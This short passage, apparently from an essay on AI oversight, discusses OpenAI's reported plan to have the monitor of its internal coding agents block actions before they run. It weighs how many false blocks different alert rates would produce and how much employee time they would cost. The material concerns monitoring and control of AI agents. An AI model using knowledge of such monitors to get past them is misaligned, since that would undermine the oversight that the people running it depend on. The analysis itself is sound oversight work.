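The monitor's role can also change while its accuracy stays the same. AINews reports that OpenAI eventually plans to have the monitor of its internal coding agents block actions before they run. That monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months. If all of them had been false blocks and each had delayed an employee by an hour, the delays would have totaled about seven hours a day. OpenAI could probably tolerate blocking at its present threshold or a lower one. A company whose monitor raises 408 alerts a day would first have to find out how much time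 its false blocks would waste.
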